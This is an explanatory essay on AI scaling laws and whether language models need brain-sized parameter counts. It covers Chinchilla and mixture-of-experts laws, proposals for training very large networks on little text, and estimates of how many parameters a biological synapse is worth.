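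A developer could train a brain-sized dense network on much less text, but according to the formula, this would waste compute. Training a network with 10^14 parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens, as many as Kimi K2 used, would take 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP and leave the loss 0.038 above the floor E, nearly all of it from the text penalty. A dense network with 4.4 trillion parameters could reach the same loss with a fifth of the compute if it were trained on 66 trillion tokens. This saving is the strongest reason to stop far short of brain size, but it applies only while a developer can still find fresh text.

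All of these figures are extrapolations. A network of 10^14 parameters is about 6,000 times larger than the largest in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, and their projections stop at 10 trillion parameters. At 10 trillion, their first two methods already give noticeably different results, 216 trillion and 292 trillion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the exponent a has an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. When the line is extended from Chinchilla to 10^14 parameters, that interval alone produces a range of 7 to 29 tokens per parameter.

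Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their results at high compute, which would make the best networks even smaller, and their training texts longer, than they estimated. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work by Bi and others, which found that a lower ratio of tokens to parameters is best when the text is of higher quality. Even at 7 tokens per parameter, training a dense brain-sized network would still take 4 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 100,000 times Kimi K2's total.

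### The cost of running a network

Training happens once, but a network in public use needs compute for every token it reads or writes. Each of those tokens takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, a third of what a training token takes. Once a network has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, running it has used as much compute as training it.

A developer who expects many users should therefore choose a network smaller than the Chinchilla law recommends. A network half the size recommended for Gopher's budget would match the recommended network's loss if it trained on 2.5 times as much text. Training would cost 26% more, but each token it processed afterwards would cost half as much. The smaller network would be cheaper overall once it had processed about 2.1 trillion tokens for users.

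*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Some developers train small networks on far more text because small networks are cheap to run. Kimi K2 shows how far practice has moved from that ratio, with about 480 training tokens per active parameter.

### What mixture-of-experts networks change

A mixture-of-experts network uses only some of its parameters on each token. A scaling law for these networks therefore needs at least one more variable, sparsity, which is roughly the share of parameters inactive for a given token.

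In 2022 Clark and others found that the benefit of adding experts to mixture-of-experts networks shrank as the networks grew. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Clark's team had trained every network on the same number of tokens, which could make the benefit look too small. Ludziejewski and others later adjusted the length of training and the size of the experts, and found that mixture-of-experts networks could beat dense ones at any budget.

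In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), a study done at Apple, Abnar, Shah and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and sparsities at several compute budgets and fitted a surface to the losses. At every budget, the loss kept falling as sparsity rose. The best total number of parameters also rose with sparsity, while the best number of active parameters fell. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so a network can be trained on more text within the same budget.

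Abnar and colleagues still found a best total size for each level of sparsity. Networks larger than that were trained on too little text to make use of their parameters. Sparser networks also did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss. Abnar and colleagues suspect that such tasks depend on how much computation the network does on each token. In their tests, having networks write out their reasoning before answering helped mixture-of-experts networks more than dense ones.

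In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group measured how much compute a sparse design saves. They trained more than 300 networks with up to 28 billion parameters and estimated, for each mixture-of-experts design, how much more compute a dense network would need to reach the same loss. This advantage grew as the share of active parameters fell and as the compute budget grew. To check the prediction, they trained a sparse network with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense network with 6.1 billion, both on the same 1 trillion tokens. The sparse network did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

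*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) puts the theoretically best active share much higher, at 40% for a network of 30 billion total parameters and 22% for one of 671 billion. Kimi K2 uses 3%. Much of the difference probably arises because the paper fixes total size, so activating more parameters adds compute, whereas Abnar and colleagues fixed compute. The paper also treats its theoretical optimum as too expensive to build, and gives a practical range that includes smaller active shares.

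The most useful correction comes from hardware. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), working at Amazon, fitted a scaling law to networks with up to 79 billion total parameters. Counting only FLOP, they also found that sparser networks were always better within the range they tested. For a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, the law's predicted optimum was the sparsest design available, with 98.5% of parameters inactive.

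But chips spend a smaller share of their time on useful arithmetic when a network is very sparse, because the machines must store all the experts and send each token to whichever chips hold the right ones. Sarkar and colleagues modelled a small cluster with five days to train. Once more than 96% of the parameters were inactive, the cluster could no longer deliver the planned compute in time. The best design for that cluster was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest design could reach in the same five days. That is slightly more than the gap the Chinchilla formula gives between Gopher and Chinchilla. Faster connections within the cluster would change the best level of sparsity, so the result does not set a permanent limit.

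### A sparse network the size of a brain

An informal estimate that circulates online applies these findings to a network the size of a human brain. It assumes 250 trillion synapses, which is within the range from AI Impacts, and a network that uses one in 32 of its parameters on each token, or about 8 trillion active parameters. At 350 training tokens per active parameter, the network would need about 2,700 trillion tokens. Training would take 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The estimate gives 2 × 10^29, but the difference is minor given how uncertain the inputs are.

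The figure of 350 comes from multiplying three numbers and rounding down. The first is 40 tokens per parameter, from Meta's experiments with its dense Llama 3 networks. The second is 6, because the network is sparse, and the third is 1.5, because the best ratio seems to rise slowly with compute. The 6 is the least certain. Abnar and colleagues' main text supports raising the ratio for sparse networks but does not give that number.

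Tian and colleagues' formulas provide a rough check on the factor of six. They show how best to divide compute between more text and more compute per token, both for dense networks and for a mixture-of-experts design with 7.8% of its experts active. At 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the upper end of the runs the formulas are based on, the sparse design should be trained on 2.6 times as many tokens per active parameter as the dense one. If the formulas still held at 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP, the factor would be about 9. Six is therefore plausible, but nobody has tested it at anything like this scale.

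With 20 tokens per active parameter, the same network would need about 160 trillion tokens and 7 × 10^27 FLOP, each about a seventeenth of what the higher ratio requires. Training would cost less, but according to the mixture-of-experts laws, the network would have too little text, and a smaller one could perform as well for the same money.

A dense network with 250 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would need 5,000 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10^30 FLOP. The sparse design, at 350 tokens per active parameter, would need almost 60 times less compute but still more than half as much text.

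### Storing facts in cheap parameters

People who expect brain-sized networks can reply that these laws limit active parameters much more than total ones. Kimi K3 has far more total parameters than GPT-3 but fewer active ones, which fits this pattern. If developers find even cheaper ways to add inactive parameters, the total could keep rising long after the active count has levelled off.

One way is to give the network a lookup table. A language model does two rather different jobs, working things out and recalling fixed patterns such as names and stock phrases. An ordinary transformer has no table for recall, so it spends several layers of computation recognising a familiar name. Separating the two jobs also suggests an extreme version of the case for small networks, in which a small core would do the reasoning and look up most of its facts elsewhere.

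In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University built such a table, called Engram. At each position in the text, the program uses a fixed formula to convert the last few tokens into row numbers. It fetches those rows, each a list of numbers learned in training, and compares them with what the network has computed about the context so far. If the rows don't fit the context, a gate reduces their influence to almost nothing. Otherwise the network adds them to its working state. As with the tables in the Persia recommender, extra rows add almost no arithmetic.

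Cheng and colleagues tested how useful the table was by keeping total and active parameters fixed and moving some of the inactive ones from experts to Engram. Moving 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters worked best. In networks with about 10 billion total parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.725 to 1.711. Moving too many made the network worse, because a table only retrieves stored information and can't replace the experts' computation.

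Cheng and colleagues then compared two networks with 27 billion parameters and the same compute per token, one with Engram and one without. The Engram version scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, as one might expect from a better memory, and, more surprisingly, 5.0 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They think the table handles routine recall that the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more layers free for other work.

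The table can also be stored in cheaper memory. A mixture-of-experts router selects experts using results computed partway through the network, so the computer can't identify them in advance. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can start fetching rows while the GPU is still working on earlier layers. When Cheng and colleagues ran a network with a 100-billion-parameter table in the host computer's ordinary memory, the delay reduced its speed by less than 3%.

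This makes a brain-sized total easier to imagine than the dense calculation does. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues attached tables of increasing size, up to about 13 billion parameters, to a network of 3 billion parameters, and the loss fell steadily as the tables grew. But even the 100-billion-parameter table was only a thousandth the size of a brain-sized network. Training also updates a row only when one of its phrases occurs in the text, and a small share of phrases accounts for most of what people write. In a table a thousand times larger, most of the added rows would probably be for phrases that rarely occur in the training text, so they would have little chance of becoming useful.

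## The view that a brain-sized network needs little text

The Chinchilla law implies that a dense brain-sized network should train on more than a hundred times as much text as Kimi K2 did. Yet humans learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of that much language. A few people conclude that a very large network could also learn from little text if engineers trained it differently.

### More synapses than seconds

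Geoffrey Hinton, who helped introduce backpropagation, compared the number of synapses in the brain with the length of a human life in a Reddit question-and-answer session in November 2014 (KDnuggets, *Geoff Hinton AMA*, 2014). The brain has about 10^14 synapses, he wrote, and a person lives for only about 10^9 seconds (some 32 years), so "we have a lot more parameters than data" (*Geoffrey Hinton AMA*, 2016). That is 100,000 synapses for every second of life, whereas Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 training tokens.

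In an interview on AIhub, Hinton also estimated that a person's eyes fixate 5 to 10 billion times in a life, which leaves at least 10,000 synapses for each fixation. The same ratio applied to MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, gives a network of about half a billion parameters. That is far larger than the task needs, but Hinton said such a network works. It soon makes no errors on the training images, and then it stops learning before the extra parameters can do harm.

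In 2014 he argued that the brain must learn mostly from unlabelled perception, because only the senses could constrain it with 100,000 numbers every second. He did not infer that it needs little data. He also thought that noise might help. Neurons fire irregularly, and this was one motivation for dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on chance patterns in the data. He told an interviewer in O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI* that with this kind of noise "you can afford to use a much bigger model".

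Because of language models, he later came to believe that artificial networks may learn better than brains do. He estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had 500 billion to a trillion connections, and said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person (Fortune, 2023). In an interview that Digital Scholarship reposted, he took this to mean that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

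If Hinton is right, the brain's size is no reason to build an equally large network. But he compares stored knowledge, and the brain's extra synapses may serve another purpose. People know far less than chatbots but often cope better with unfamiliar problems.

### Gwern Branwen's proposal

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, builds a training method on that second possibility in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024). He starts from puzzles such as why language models can recall whole pages after one reading yet make baffling mistakes on simple problems, while people forget most of what they read and generalise well. He suspects that memorising gets in the way of understanding. Ordinary training takes a network to the nearest parameters that give a low loss, and these largely encode memorised text and statistical shortcuts. The parameters that would capture the rule behind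 the examples may be very different, and he thinks a network needs an enormous surplus of parameters to have a smooth route from one to the other.

His network would therefore be dense, with more than 10 trillion parameters and possibly more than 100 trillion. He also wants it deep and narrow, because he believes wide networks memorise more. The size is a rough guess. In experiments where networks move from memorising to a general rule, they tend to be several orders of magnitude larger than the task seems to require, so if GPT-4 has about 1 trillion parameters, the right size might be near 100 trillion. He gets a similar figure from a theoretical paper in which Bubeck and Sellke argue that a network needs many more parameters to fit its data smoothly than to fit it at all. If the fit isn't smooth, a tiny change to an image can change the category the network assigns it.

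The training text would be only about 100 million words long. That is about the amount used in BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Engineers would remove duplicates, filter strictly for quality and keep the text as varied as possible, so that the network gains little from memorising any one passage. If they ran short of good text, they could train on it several times.

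During training, the learning rate would rise and fall in cycles. A high rate moves the parameters a long way at each step and makes the loss jump, then the network settles again as the rate falls, ideally into a better solution. The "catapulting" in the title refers to repeatedly throwing the network out of its current solution in this way. Engineers might also add heavy weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. This makes memorising harder, because exact recall tends to need large weights.

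For most of the run, the results would look poor because performance on unseen text would hardly improve, even as the loss on the training text reached new lows from cycle to cycle. Then, if Branwen is right, the network would begin to replace memorised answers with general methods, and many abilities would appear at about the same time. The network would remember little of what it had read, but engineers could afterwards prune it to a more practical size and train it on a large collection of facts.

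Branwen proposes testing the method first on arithmetic, where language models can get common problems right without having learned a correct procedure. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems as a test and train small networks at several scales, some in the usual way and some by catapulting. He would judge the methods by how fast errors on the hard problems fall as training grows, not by the average score, on which the usual networks might well do better. If those errors fall faster with catapulting, the new method must overtake the old one at some scale, and researchers could then look inside the network for a real arithmetic procedure. He suggests a similar test with image classifiers, using pictures altered to fool them.

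He labels his confidence in the proposal "unlikely". He also says essentially no research exists on language models above 10 trillion parameters, or on cyclical learning rates in large language models.

### Grokking and double descent

Two known effects make the idea less strange. One is grokking, which Power and others named in 2021 after training a small network on part of a simple arithmetic problem. As Branwen recounts it, the network soon memorised every training example but got nearly all the unseen examples wrong. The researchers kept training it, and it began to improve on the unseen examples long after it had stopped making errors on the training set.

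The usual explanation relies on weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights during training. The network needs large weights to memorise all its examples, but smaller ones are enough for a rule that produces every answer, so weight decay gradually favours the rule. The network memorises first because that solution is quicker to find.

In double descent, a network's performance on new data first improves as the network grows, then gets worse, and then improves again. Nakkiran and others (2019) found this pattern in several types of network, including transformers. The worst point comes roughly where the network is just large enough to fit all its training data. Fitting a curve to points on a graph shows why. A curve with exactly as many adjustable constants as there are points has only one way to pass through them all, and it usually swings wildly between them. With far more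 constants, many curves pass through every point, and training tends to settle on a fairly smooth one.

Double descent therefore removes one objection to training a brain-sized network on little text, since having more parameters than data need not ruin it. But it doesn't show that the network would do as well as one trained on more text. Grokking is closer to what Branwen needs, because the network gets much better without any new data. However, a simple arithmetic problem has a short rule that gives every answer, and most of what a language model has to predict, such as names, dates and idioms, follows no such rule. Branwen calls literally grokking a full-size language model impossible, because even the tiniest problems can take hours, but he hopes his learning-rate cycles and small dataset would cause the same change sooner.

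### Training on fixed text with ample compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested a less extreme version of the idea in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained every network on the same 200 million tokens of web text, using as much compute as they found helpful, and measured the loss on held-out text. The networks had between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so the largest had seven parameters per token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio.

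With the usual settings, neither repetition nor size helped for long. A network of 300 million parameters got worse after too many passes through the text, and one of 1.4 billion did worse than one of 600 million. The lowest loss was 3.75. Weak weight decay turned out to be much of the problem. The standard value is 0.1, but the two largest networks needed 3.2. Once the researchers had tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each size, every larger network did better than the one before, and the loss followed

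L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The two smaller networks made 16 passes through the text and the two larger ones made eight.

The formula supports Branwen in one respect, because extra parameters do no harm if weight decay is strong enough. But it counts against him on how much they could help. For the largest network, with 1.4 billion parameters, the second term is only about 0.035, so a single network of any size, trained this way on the same text, could improve on it by no more than that. Ten times as many parameters would capture nine tenths of that gain. The results give no sign that a network would suddenly learn differently at brain size.

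Training several networks separately and averaging their outputs worked better than enlarging one. Three networks of 300 million parameters each together reached a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single network. Kim and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size and estimated a loss of 3.17, which the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. To match the best system they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, the usual recipe would need 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that these multiples stay about the same as the amount of text grows.

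The final network needn't be large either. The team had an ensemble of eight networks write new text. They then trained one new network, an eighth of the ensemble's size, on a mixture of that text and the original text. This smaller network kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

A fivefold saving is useful, but it is far smaller than the gap between people and language models. One hundred million words are about 130 million tokens, and Kimi K2 trained on more than 100,000 times as many. If the saving held at 10^12 tokens, about 600 times more text than the team tested, training on them would be as effective as training on about 5 trillion tokens without the saving, which is a third of Kimi K2's total.

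Work published in 2026 has not strengthened the case that size is decisive. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, concludes that when the supply of text is fixed, training a smaller network for longer can be as good a use of compute as training a larger one. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats heavy weight decay and ensembles as one way to use compute once the text has run out, and studies an alternative, which is an extra round of training before the network sees any natural language.

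### The price if the view is right

Suppose a dense network of 10^14 parameters could nevertheless learn all it needed from 10^12 tokens. By the 6ND rule, one pass would take 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 200 times Kimi K2's pretraining compute but only 1/2,000 of the compute-optimal amount for that size under the Chinchilla law. Scaling Patel's estimate of $300 million for a compute-optimal network of 1 trillion parameters by compute gives a cost of about $1.5 billion on 2023 chips, which several companies could afford. This figure does not account for the difficulty of storing so large a network.

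With the amount of text fixed, compute rises in proportion to network size, whereas under the Chinchilla law it rises with the square of the size. The table shows how quickly the gap grows. The eight-pass column uses the number of passes over the text that suited the larger Stanford networks.

| Dense parameters | FLOP, one pass over 100 million words | FLOP, one pass over 10^12 tokens | FLOP, eight passes over 10^12 tokens | FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter |
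|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 8 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^32 |
| 10^16 | 8 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^29 | 1.2 × 10^34 |

Eight passes would bring the cost of the smallest network to about $12 billion at Patel's rate, and an ensemble would multiply that again. However, training a brain-sized network for one pass over the dataset Branwen has in mind takes only about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. Time could be a bigger obstacle there than compute, because he expects catapulting to need a great many sequential steps, and a larger cluster can't shorten such a run by much.

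A developer who needed so little text could also be far choosier about it. One trillion tokens is over 300 times the size of the English Wikipedia used to train GPT-3, so the developer would need much more than encyclopaedias but could leave out most of the unreliable web. One hundred million words is about 4% of that Wikipedia. One person reading 250 words a minute in normal working hours could read it all in a little over three years, so a modest team of editors could check every claim in it.

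However, a network can't learn a fact that appears nowhere in its text. Better generalisation might let it work out many things from few examples, but not the date of a treaty or the dose of a drug. Branwen therefore wants to train the finished network on a large collection of facts, and at that stage the developer has to worry about unreliable sources again.

### What evolution may supply

The comparison with a child assumes that the child starts from nothing. Evolution shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years and may have given them much of what a network gets from pretraining. Hinton made this point on a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT. He said people used to compare how much an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network could learn from a few examples. The difference is much smaller, he said, between the student and a large language model on a task new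 to both. People have "a very, very rich prior", and he saw no reason why a machine couldn't have one too.

One of the Stanford experiments supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter network that Meta had pretrained and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies that saw 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The team had saved far less data when it started from random parameters. If humans also need little data because they do not start from scratch, a brain-sized network with random initial parameters would need trillions of tokens like any other.

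People who doubt that humans inherit much ready-made skill usually point to the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so evolution can't have set the strength of each synapse in advance. Branwen adds that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain, and that the search for major mutations behind human intelligence has failed. Human babies also need more than 5,000 hours before they can crawl, whereas some prey animals run within hours of birth, which is odd if people inherit so much skill.

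However, a genome can greatly reduce the data a brain needs without storing any knowledge. The rule for changing synapses, the broad wiring plan and what holds a baby's attention might all take few bits to specify, and any of them could speed up learning enormously. Branwen doubts that the learning rule is special, because researchers have proposed biologically plausible ones since 1949 and none has beaten the standard method for artificial networks. But that is evidence only against the rules people have thought of. The genome argument makes inherited facts implausible but not inherited ways of learning, so the brain's ability to learn from little data doesn't by itself show that the number of synapses is responsible.

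### What the senses supply

Children learn from what they see, hear and touch as well as from language, and Hinton's 2014 argument depended on how much data the senses deliver. Branwen replies that raw sensory input is extremely repetitive, and that the content of an image is equivalent to a few hundred or a thousand tokens. He notes that adding images to text has not much changed the rate at which language models improve with scale. His strongest point is that people who are deaf or blind may do worse on language tasks but often reason normally about new problems, which would be impossible if intelligence depended on the full flow of sensory data.

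His objection greatly narrows the data gap between people and language models, but the brain still has far more connections than the scaling laws would recommend. Multiplying his figure for tokens per image by Hinton's 10 billion fixations gives a lifetime total of several trillion to 10 trillion tokens, close to the pretraining text of a modern language model. Successive glances around the same room repeat most of their content, so the useful amount must be much smaller, though nobody knows how much smaller. Even 10 trillion tokens would leave the brain with ten synapses per token, 200 times the Chinchilla ratio.

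Another explanation is that children choose what to learn, by asking questions and trying things out, and so get more from each example. Branwen is unconvinced, because children happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

### The missing demonstration

Nobody has shown that a very large network learns from little text in the way the proposal requires. The largest single network in the Stanford study would have to be 70,000 times as large to reach brain size. M6-10T had an extreme surplus of parameters, and Alibaba reported no leap in ability. But it was a mixture-of-experts network, which Branwen considers a risky choice for catapulting, and its full set of parameters trained only briefly. It is therefore weak evidence about how a dense network would perform after long training with strong weight decay.

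Branwen explains the lack of evidence by arguing that the Chinchilla result gave developers a good reason to stop enlarging their networks, and that anyone who did try catapulting would see poor results for so long that they would probably give up. Standard tests would also mislead them, since most measure the memorised knowledge that such a network lacks. All this may be true, but it also means that a failed large run could not refute the idea, because the run might have stopped too soon. The arithmetic test is fairer, since the idea predicts a measurable change in small networks that cost little to train, but Branwen reports no results from it.

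## Whether one synapse is worth one parameter

Calling a network of 10^14 parameters brain-sized assumes that a synapse is worth about one parameter. If a synapse were worth a tenth of a parameter, ByteDance's reported network of up to 10 trillion parameters would already be the size of a brain. At a thousand parameters per synapse, even a network of 10^16 parameters would be only a tenth of that size. Researchers have tried to estimate the ratio from how hard a neuron is to imitate, how much information a synapse can store and how much arithmetic the brain does. Their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

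### Imitating one neuron

A real neuron does more with its inputs than an artificial unit. It collects them on dendrites, branching fibres where nearby synapses affect one another before any signal reaches the cell body. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which certain calcium channels make a dendrite respond most strongly to inputs that only just reach its threshold, and less to stronger ones. This lets the dendrite detect when exactly one of two inputs is active. A single standard artificial unit can't do this, because its output never falls as the sum of its inputs rises.

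Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured this complexity by training artificial networks to copy a simulated neuron. The simulation was a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with 12 ion channels in each small compartment of its dendrites. They sent random trains of pulses to the model's synapses, recorded its voltage and output pulses, and trained the networks to predict both from the inputs, millisecond by millisecond.

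As a check, they first copied a much simpler textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and sends a pulse at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit was enough. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to copy the pyramidal cell, but a temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters to a sliding window of recent inputs, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels. On new inputs it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.9911 at predicting pulses, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

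Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. They pass more current when the voltage around them is already high, so the effect of one synapse depends on its neighbours' activity, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did just as well, scoring 0.9913 on pulses and accounting for 95.0% of the variation in voltage.

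*In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research centre at the Hebrew University, equates a full neuron with 600 to 900 artificial units, about the total in five to seven layers of 128 units each. The parameter count is much higher. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* gives 9.2 million for the seven-layer network, but reports that four layers performed almost as well.

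Beniaguev and colleagues warned that their network set only an upper bound on the size needed, and they released their data so that others could look for smaller networks. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) describe one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. Their model has a small set of memory units whose values decay slowly, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. At each moment, a small network updates these values based on the new inputs and the previous values. The leanest version first sums neighbouring inputs in groups, roughly as a branch of a dendrite does.

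The table compares designs that predict the simulated cell's pulses about equally well. The cell has 1,278 input channels. The last column treats all 16 billion neurons of the human cortex as copies of this cell, which is crude because the cell comes from a rat and is an unusually large type.

| Design | Parameters for one neuron | Parameters per input | Total for 16 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
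| Temporal convolutional network | 9.2 million | 7,200 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| LSTM, an older type of network with memory | 266,000 | 210 | 4 × 10^15 |
| Leaky memory model | 53,000 | 41 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Leaky memory model with branches | 8,000 | 6 | 1.3 × 10^14 |

With the design that uses the fewest parameters, the total is close to the 1.5 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex. This is partly luck, but the change from the first row to the last shows that most of the 9.2 million parameters were needed only because the network was poorly chosen.

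Even six parameters per input may overstate how much a neuron learns. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning changes only the first layer of their network, which represents the synapses, while the deeper layers describe how that type of cell works and stay fixed. If so, all neurons of a type could share the deeper parameters, and each neuron would learn only a few numbers per synapse. However, Spieler and colleagues cite evidence that learning also changes parts of the neuron other than its synapses, which would raise the number of learned parameters.

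A faithful copy of a brain cell also reproduces every detail of its timing, whether or not thinking depends on those details. Brains are inefficient at imitating chips too. A person needs a great many neurons and perhaps a minute to multiply two five-digit numbers, which a chip does in one operation.

A more useful test is whether networks with the same number of parameters perform better when their neurons are more complex. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) fixed the total number of parameters in networks of leaky memory neurons, so making each neuron more complex meant having fewer of them. Neurons of intermediate complexity were best at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. With four times as many parameters, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.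 Complex neurons may therefore be a sensible design for a brain, and perhaps for larger artificial networks. But the parameters that made each neuron complex were included in the fixed total, so the result gives no reason to multiply the brain's synapse count by thousands to estimate its parameter count.

In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for much larger networks because the brain has roughly 10^14 synapses and its neurons are more complex than artificial units. They think human-level intelligence may therefore require 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21, though they don't claim to know whether AI will need networks this large. They propose building trained networks directly into materials such as nanostructured glass, which might hold far more parameters than today's chips.

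Ten parameters per synapse, or 10^15 in total, is in line with the leanest model in the table. Getting near 10^18 requires 9.2 million parameters for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, including the granule cells of the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each. Reaching 10^21 would take more than 10 billion parameters per neuron, over a thousand times as many as the seven-layer network had. Wright and colleagues offer the larger figures as a hypothesis, and the attempts to imitate a neuron give them little support.

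### How many bits a synapse holds

Many synapses in the cortex and hippocampus sit on spines, tiny bulbs on the dendrite, and synapses on larger spines are stronger. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength (*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, 2015). They examined a block of tissue about six thousandths of a millimetre across from the rat hippocampus, a structure involved in forming new memories.

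In a few places, the output fibre of one neuron made two synapses on the same dendrite of another. Both synapses therefore had the same history of signals, and they should be the same size if the brain adjusts synaptic strength precisely. In 17 such pairs from three rats, the sizes were nearly the same. The standard deviation within a typical pair was 8.3% of the mean volume, compared with 39% for spines that shared an input fibre but were on different dendrites.

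The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. With a spread of 8.3%, each distinct size must then be about 17% larger than the one before, so the number of sizes is

log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26

A choice among 26 possibilities carries log2(26), or about 4.7 bits.

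A synapse can't reach 4.7 bits of precision quickly, because a pulse often fails to release any of the chemical that carries the signal across. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to half of all pulses would have to average the results of 145 pulses, which takes 2.4 minutes at one pulse a second. A synapse that responds to only a tenth would need 1,306 pulses, or 22 minutes. A single pulse therefore conveys much less than 4.7 bits.

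Samavat, Bartol and colleagues lowered the estimate slightly in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), using the same block of tissue and a method that does not depend on the 69% threshold. They sorted 288 spine heads into bins as wide as the typical difference within a pair and found 24 distinguishable sizes, give or take about five. That would be 4.59 bits if every size were equally common, but it is 4.1 bits with the frequencies they observed.

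The method is sounder, but it still relies on ten pairs of spines from one tiny sample. The figure also varies with location in the brain and recent activity. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat, 2022) reports that in another layer of the hippocampus, the number of distinct spine sizes rose to 10, or 3 bits, within half an hour of stimulation that strengthens synapses.

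At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold about 59 terabytes, whereas 10^14 parameters take up 200 terabytes at two bytes each. By this measure, a synapse is worth about 0.3 of a parameter. Wright and colleagues assume one byte per parameter in their own storage estimate, which would raise the ratio to 0.6. Both ratios are based on the storage a parameter takes up, but a trained parameter may hold far less useful information than that storage allows.

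A synapse can also store information through its location. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts this separately from strength. For example, if a neuron could grow a new synapse on any of 1,000 targets, the choice of target would store about 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's strength. In an ordinary dense network, the designer fixes which units connect, so a parameter stores information only through its value.

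These are all limits on storage, and a brain may be unable to use all of its capacity. The same paper distinguishes what an observer with direct access to every synapse could read from what a network can retrieve through its own activity. According to *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026), there has been no established framework for measuring the information in a network's connections as a whole. Multiplying the bits per synapse by the number of synapses therefore gives a capacity, but how much of it is used is unknown.

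### Comparing parts of the brain with networks

An informal comparison that circulates online matches the sizes of artificial networks against the parts of the cortex that do similar jobs. It counts each synapse as one parameter and assumes 1,000 synapses per cortical neuron. It estimates that the main language areas, which make up about 6% of the cortex, have 400 to 700 billion parameters. PaLM, one of the largest language models when the comparison was written, had 540 billion, which suggested that brains and networks need about the same number of parameters for language.

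That agreement depends on the low synapse count. The table shows the calculation repeated with the same shares of the cortex but the measured total of 1.5 × 10^14 synapses.

| Function | Share of cortex | Synapses, at 1,000 per neuron | Synapses, at 1.5 × 10^14 in total | A network with a related job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 6% | 1 trillion | 9 trillion | PaLM, 540 billion parameters |
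| Vision | 30% | 5 trillion | 45 trillion | Stable Diffusion, an image generator, about 1 billion |
| Hearing | 7% | 1 trillion | 11 trillion | Whisper, a speech recogniser, 1 to 2 billion |

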